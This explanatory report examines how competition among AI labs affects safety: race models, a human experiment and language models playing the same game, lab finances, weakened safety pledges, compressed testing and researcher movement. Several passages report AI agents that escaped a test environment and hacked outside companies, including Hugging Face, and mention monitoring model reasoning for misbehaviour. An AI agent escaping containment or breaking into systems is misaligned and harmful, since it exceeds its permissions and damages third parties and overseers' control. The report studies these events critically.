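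*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of firms that have limited resources. Each firm can spend on speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, or on safety, which makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and doom is more likely when it does.

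When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning. If a catastrophe would cost every developer the same, whoever caused it, then the cost, however large, cancels out when each developer decides whether to wait or deploy. But this holds only if a rival would otherwise deploy something just as dangerous, and it fails if part of the cost falls only on whoever is responsible, for example through legal liability.

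The same critical number of firms determines whether it is wise to restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom more likely if the number of firms is above the critical number, but less likely if it is below, because firms then spend some of the extra resources on safety. A government that restricted chips in an industry with only a few firms could therefore slow development and still make the eventual AGI more dangerous.

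In Gan's model, two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 percent, and four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. These figures assume that an extra lab changes how hard the others race but adds no danger just by existing. If each lab instead adds its own risk, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

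In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, there is an exception in which adding teams lowers the risk of disaster. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

Most of these results favor fewer developers, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But if only one lab survived, it would have enormous power, a risk that neither their model nor Gan's includes. Even if the American labs merged, they would still have Chinese competitors.

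A developer could also slow down alone and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can work if its commitment is credible, because rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. In Gan's model, however, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, about a quarter of the way to what a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals might even speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

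Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes that executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in AI may want industry-wide rules because these would let them be careful without losing to their rivals. Racing and asking for rules can therefore both be in a company's interest, though this doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

Gan's idealized version of open source would also remove the pressure to race, without reducing the number of labs. If every lab published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Armstrong and colleagues worried about a different kind of openness, in which a team learns how far ahead its rival is but doesn't get the rival's methods. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and what they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

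### When rivals can wait or customers will pay

In Gan's model, the race weakens considerably when winning depends less on speed. A lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning. If each month of lead counted for half as much, labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. If each month counted for twice as much, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent.

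Labs in these models also choose how careful or how fast to be only once. Real developers can change their minds when they see a danger coming. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their pace over time, and a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but the product has already done some harm, and the firm pays for only part of that harm. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

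Competition can then push both firms to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. Similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, and a head start is worth most when the rival's product also works. Competition can also make firms too slow, because each may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first and reveal whether the technology is safe. As the danger rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. If the danger is high enough, both test first, as they would to maximize their joint profit. Sometimes both releasing early and both waiting are stable outcomes, as in an assurance game. Choi and colleagues attribute a rush in such cases to the fear of missing out.

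Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down and brings it no customers, but customers want much of what companies call safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency suffers, so it will pay more for a safer model or spend its own money making the model safer.

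Competition among the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. But competition can also cut their profits so far that total spending on safety falls. The provider may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. The main model has only one provider, so Tsoy does not establish what competition between frontier developers would do.

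Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hit its competitors just as hard.

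## Evidence that competition changes what developers do

Formal models explain why rivals might cut safety, but they can't show whether real people or companies do. To study how people behave under this kind of pressure, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company competing with another participant's for "technological supremacy."

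### A race between strangers

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing what the other had picked. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player also earned points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser could not suffer a setback, so it kept its points.

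In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, each would get an average of about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better if both always chose Safe. But the smallest advantage decides the race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe round. That player would get an average of about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60 percent, or 99 at 90 percent.

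Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles they chose, did not predict how they played.

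They then looked for other patterns in the data. Findings of this kind are less reliable than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest was that players responded in kind. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

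If the larger figure reflects cause and effect, one extra Unsafe choice by a player raises the chance of an Unsafe reply by about 15 percentage points. It would then lead to fewer than 0.2 further Unsafe choices in total, on average, so recklessness would have spread between these players without escalating.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely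 to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, possibly in part because Unsafe moves are faster and so reckless players tend to get ahead.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game and compared them with the human participants. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

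| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model matched the variety of human play. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. Opus 5 also responded to the danger much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

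The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it was a weak predictor for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time in races with three, four and five players, so this rate did not rise steadily with the number of players. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results are a poor test of the theoretical models that predict more danger with more competitors.

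The models' instructions mattered far more than any of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How a language model plays such a game is therefore weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

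A sensible-looking series of moves may not be evidence that a model follows the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do better.

### From players to companies

Companies differ from participants playing for £2 in ways that could make them more or less careful. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, so players could not ignore harm to others the way labs do in Gan's model. Companies also have more to win, but they have customers, regulators and reputations to consider, and they can talk to their rivals. The game also paid two reckless players more per round than two safe ones, so some of the recklessness may not have been a response to the rival.

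The experiment's most useful result for understanding companies is that people responded more clearly to what their rivals did than to how dangerous the race was. If executives behave the same way, a competitor's visible move will influence them more than warnings about risk. Testing this requires evidence of what companies have done.

### Money, chips and models

A frontier developer raises money to buy computing power, uses it to train and run models, sells access to them, and cites the revenue to raise more money. Anthropic went through this cycle very quickly in 2026. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* reports that in April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Some of Amazon's investment therefore returns to it as sales. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion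 a month for computing power, although SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

Better models bring in more revenue than weaker ones. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a slowdown by the company's standards and attributes it mainly to users preferring rivals' models. Demand may also have been seasonally low. If Mowshowitz is right, falling behind can slow a lab's revenue growth within a quarter.

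Investors still responded to the growth. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, about $965 billion when it filed to go public, and about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

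A company that has promised to buy years of computing power will find it harder to slow down. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz estimates about $800 billion for computing power alone. At the third-quarter rate, the lower figure equals more than six years of revenue and the higher one about twelve. Anthropic can meet these bills comfortably only if it keeps growing. It still has some flexibility. Mowshowitz notes that it held $131 billion in cash before the share sale, and either side can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice.

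Much of this would happen without a race, but rivalry adds pressure when investors and customers can choose a competitor. When Anthropic submitted its first draft filing on June 1, analysts argued that listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two such large offerings at once (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

OpenAI did not try to go public first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening in safety. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI was still able to seek at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

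It is also unclear whether safety concerns caused OpenAI to delay its public listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting until 2027. A major consideration at the time was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its own listing and then tumbled. The June report came almost a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. The summer's incidents may have confirmed a decision that market conditions had already made attractive. Postponing a share sale also doesn't require a company to postpone its models. On the day its search for new funding became public, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently.

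Public shareholders will not necessarily force Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. But founders with secure control may still want to win the race. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about competitors is weak evidence of a race compared with a business plan built around outpacing them.

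People outside the industry also have a reason to want the race to continue, because a slowdown could hurt their savings. Axios says that about 40 percent of the US stock market depends on the AI story, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those stocks.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic gave one of the clearest examples of a developer changing its safety rules because of competitors. On February 24, 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with the dangers of its models, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. The revised policy has a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases. It also lists some safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations," which would keep risk low if every developer adopted them.

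Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." He argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic's new policy calls for a pause only if the company is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is material.

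A company with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so it makes some sense to ask more of it. But a rule like Anthropic's works only if the company believes it is ahead. When two labs are close, each can conclude that the other is ahead, so neither has to stop, however dangerous the models have become.

OpenAI had already allowed for a similar adjustment. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more careful than the other developer. These conditions limit the damage, but a company that promises only to be more careful than its least careful rival can still weaken its safeguards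 as that rival weakens its own.

Such clauses make a competitor's behavior an official reason for a company to change its own, much as players in the experiment answered one Unsafe choice with another. Their existence doesn't show how often anyone has used them. A company may also be more honest in adopting such a clause than in making an absolute promise that it would abandon as soon as keeping it became expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at a time when its leaders thought that keeping it might matter.

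### Testing and release dates

Developers under competitive pressure can save time by shortening safety tests. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its newest models, and its sources blamed pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate its tests and to accept that the faster tests miss some problems.

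In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The timing suggests that competition with Google may have played a part, but companies also set deadlines for other reasons, and any fixed date can reduce the time available for testing.

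More serious accusations followed in 2026. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company had the information it needed to be more careful. The executives may have ignored the warnings because a competitor was about to release something, but they may also have thought the warnings were wrong.

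Employees of AI companies are better placed than outsiders to judge whether competition changes what developers do. In a July statement on slowing AI development, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." The signers are not a random sample of the industry, and blaming competition is kinder to their employers than blaming carelessness. Still, they described the same problem even though they work for rival companies, which have good reason to disagree about one another.

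### Holding back

Developers have also held models back. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become hugely popular, and said the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Anthropic was willing to give up an early lead in the market, but its decision to release Claude depended on what others had released.

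In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. A lab gives up sales when it keeps such a model from the public. But it can keep using the model internally, including to write code for the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow its progress.

OpenAI went further in July. Altman said the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Anthropic also delayed training in November. Some pauses are evidently possible despite competition, at least when the danger is recent and has publicly embarrassed the company.

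Some precautions don't depend on competitors doing the same. In September, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic will do this on its own, while its larger plan for slowing development requires the whole industry to take part. This difference fits the models well, because letting evaluators in slows a company only a little, whereas slowing its research gives its rivals time to get ahead. Caution can also help a company attract researchers who care about safety.

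Customers might also reward safety, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the same case at the White House in September, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." But that quarter's sales figures are not encouraging. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into at least two companies, yet Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, by Mowshowitz's account. Customers seem to have cared more about which models worked best for them than about safety.

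None of these cases includes a comparison that could show whether competition caused the change. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done with GPT-4o if Google had not existed, and the experiment had no group without rivals. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic twice cited other developers to explain a change of course, first when it released Claude and again when it dropped its promise to pause. But a company that wants to move faster for its own reasons can give the same explanation. To tell whether competition was the real reason, outsiders would need to know how long a lab tested equally dangerous models when rivals were close behind and when they were far behind.

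## How researchers carry methods and pressure between labs

A lab keeps its lead only until rivals learn its methods, and researchers take much of that knowledge with them when they change jobs. As a doctoral student, for example, Tomek Korbak studied ways of making language models safer. He applied them at Anthropic and then took a job at OpenAI. Careers like his spread methods for making AI safer as well as more capable, so a company that tries to stop its secrets from leaking may keep both kinds from spreading.

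### What can be written down

Some knowledge spreads without anyone changing jobs. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

Rivals can also learn from a result whose method is secret. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid most of the model's reasoning and gave few details of the training, but it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and that the model's answers improved the longer it reasoned. Other labs then knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, with a paper explaining its method. DeepSeek had probably started before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI suspected it of distillation,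 or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the four months don't measure how long it takes to copy an idea.

Other skills, which scholars call tacit knowledge, are hard to learn from a paper. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Written sources weren't enough, partly because even people who had built the laser didn't know which details mattered.

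AI researchers probably depend on tacit knowledge less than laser builders did, because anyone can copy code exactly. But running a training job on tens of thousands of chips still takes judgment, as does telling which small experiments will predict the results of a large one. Researchers also remember what failed, which papers seldom report. Someone who tells new colleagues not to bother with an idea can save them months of work without taking any documents, and the former employer will struggle to prove that anything leaked.

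### Changing jobs

Most American frontier developers are based in California, where an 1872 law voids most noncompete agreements. In many other places, these agreements can stop employees from joining a rival for a time. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Computer clusters elsewhere in California had similar rates to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that the law played a part. But workers in other Californian industries changed employers no more often than their counterparts in other states, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

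Michigan provides a better test because it began to allow noncompete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then became less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce the agreements. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialties, which many AI researchers also have. In Britain, where courts can enforce such agreements, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. Much of what these staff know may be out of date by the time they can join a competitor.

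California's employers can't solve the problem by agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies end such agreements, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their workers.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic was growing quickly from a smaller base, which explains some of the difference. Brandom (2026) wrote in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, away from OpenAI.

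Researchers also move between countries. The think tank MacroPolo traced where people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were working. Between 2019 and 2022, the share in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Some of those in China had studied or worked in America. But in 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Limiting migration would therefore do little to stop Chinese labs from training their own experts.

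### Founding a rival

People who leave a lab because they distrust it often start another. In 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first, and the two helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 to start a company focused on safety, according to Fortune (2024). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab soon afterward.

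All eight inventors of the transformer left Google, and seven of them started companies. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the technology of one of these companies, Character.AI, and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer.

Each founder may have been right that their lab would be more careful than the one they left. But each new lab also gave its rivals another reason to hurry, and adding a competitor makes the race more dangerous in most of the models discussed earlier.

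New labs can lose their founders just as quickly. In January 2026, three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. Brandom wrote the next day that two more employees were expected to follow within weeks.

### How hiring speeds up the race

In 2025, Meta led the most expensive hiring contest so far, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta that year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million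 over four years before accepting about $250 million.

Such offers make more sense when compared with the cost of computing power. Meta planned to spend about $70 billion in 2025 on data centers and other capital projects. An annual salary of $62.5 million is less than 0.1 percent of that, so Deitke would be worth the money if he made that spending 0.1 percent more productive.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his staff in response that the company was reviewing their pay. The two companies were competing harder, but this did not immediately increase the number of skilled researchers. In the longer run, high pay draws talented people into AI from other fields, which speeds up the whole industry. High pay also increases labs' need for capital. Much of it comes in shares, so employees gain when investors expect their lab to win.

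When researchers move from the leading lab to its closest rival, they can shorten the lead by slowing the leader and speeding up the rival. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If losing a team delays it by one month, and the team's knowledge saves the rival two, the lead falls to three months. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when rivals are close enough to limit the leader's precautions, halving the lead halves the level of safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead.

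A lab can protect its lead by dividing its work so that no employee knows the whole method. But this secrecy also slows the lab down, because its researchers can't easily spot one another's mistakes or build on one another's ideas. If its leaders expect the method to get out within months, they have more reason to use it quickly than to guard it.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Free movement also helps a lab replace anyone who refuses to do a job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered work on them. If George refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will get more done. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this reasoning gives no special weight to George's responsibility for what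 he himself does.

Even if only consequences matter, the argument depends on how easily an employer can replace someone. When a researcher leaves the field, employers compete for those who remain, and pay rises. Higher pay attracts some new people and leads employers to hire fewer. Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay increases the number of available researchers by *s* percent and reduces the number employers want by *d* percent. One departure lowers the total by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a researcher. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, new entrants make up two-thirds of the loss. If *s* is only 0.25, because few people have the necessary skills, they make up a fifth.

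Meta's offers suggest that the second case better describes the most sought-after researchers. A company has little reason to pay someone tens of millions of dollars a year if the next candidate is nearly as good, although it might pay partly to keep that person away from a rival. Most employees at a frontier lab are easier to replace. But even when "someone else will" is true, the other person may take longer, and the delay may be worth having if safety researchers can use the time.

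The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a project needs at least 50 of the 100 people who can do the work. If each expects the other 99 to stay, each correctly concludes that quitting on their own wouldn't stop the project. They all stay and it goes ahead, though it would have stopped if 51 had refused. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Atomic scientists faced a similar choice during the Second World War, and Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't has the same structure.

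Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many organizations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they do it, and that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. This could justify founding Anthropic only if the benefit of its influence on other labs outweighs the harm of speeding up AI development. Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, though nobody can check this by observing a world without Anthropic.

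### Recruits as a brake

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for a good influence on other companies that works partly through hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Whenever one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice, "almost without fail."

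The mechanism is plausible because labs badly want a small number of people, which gives those people bargaining power. That power is why their pay is so high, and some of them use it to ask for something other than money. It should work best for practices that candidates can see from outside and that don't slow a lab down much. But Amodei, who has an obvious interest in this account, doesn't name the practices or the companies that changed.

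Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rival companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race there too. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he doesn't think the example justifies encouraging the race, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others without being in front.

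In September 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's safety practice of giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so researchers recruited from other labs may have had nothing to do with the decision.

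Recruitment can also make the least careful lab even less careful if the researchers who care most about safety keep leaving for a more careful competitor, taking their knowledge and objections with them. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left later and two safety teams that OpenAI disbanded, one after Leike left and the other in February 2026. This sorting is dangerous even if the more careful lab wins the race, because an accident at a losing lab can still hurt everyone.

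### Leaving in protest

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had been a researcher at the two companies for three years, but at Anthropic for only four months of that time. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up those shares makes his warning more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

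Coxon's interviews were milder than his posts. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that pressure to race would eventually force any company to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that competition had already made Anthropic less careful. He had more direct knowledge of how people at the labs justified their speed, and he said they sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China.

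Anthropic responded that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI and that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate. Coxon also wanted coordination, beginning with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at Anthropic, saying the company was trying its best.

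The two men held similar beliefs, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he could still influence how it built its models, while Coxon left and could speak without worrying about his employer or his shares. Anthropic probably lost little research from Coxon's departure alone, since he had worked there only briefly, but leaving got him the attention of politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised legislation to pause AI development. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported in October that he would testify before the City Council, at its speaker's request, on the same day as representatives of the biggest AI companies.

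Resignations don't always have this effect. At least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had left publicly within about a week that February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a letter that "the world is in peril." Coxon gave his warning after AI agents had broken into real companies, when the danger was easier for the public to imagine.

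### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and called this a breach of trust. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside experts.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to help investigate the hacking of Hugging Face. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing.

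Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehavior. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three also deny leaking a story about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their efforts.

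Wang says that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. By her account, she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge. Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say those for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written as they worked. Even if the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because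 of who they were, and no public evidence shows whether it did.

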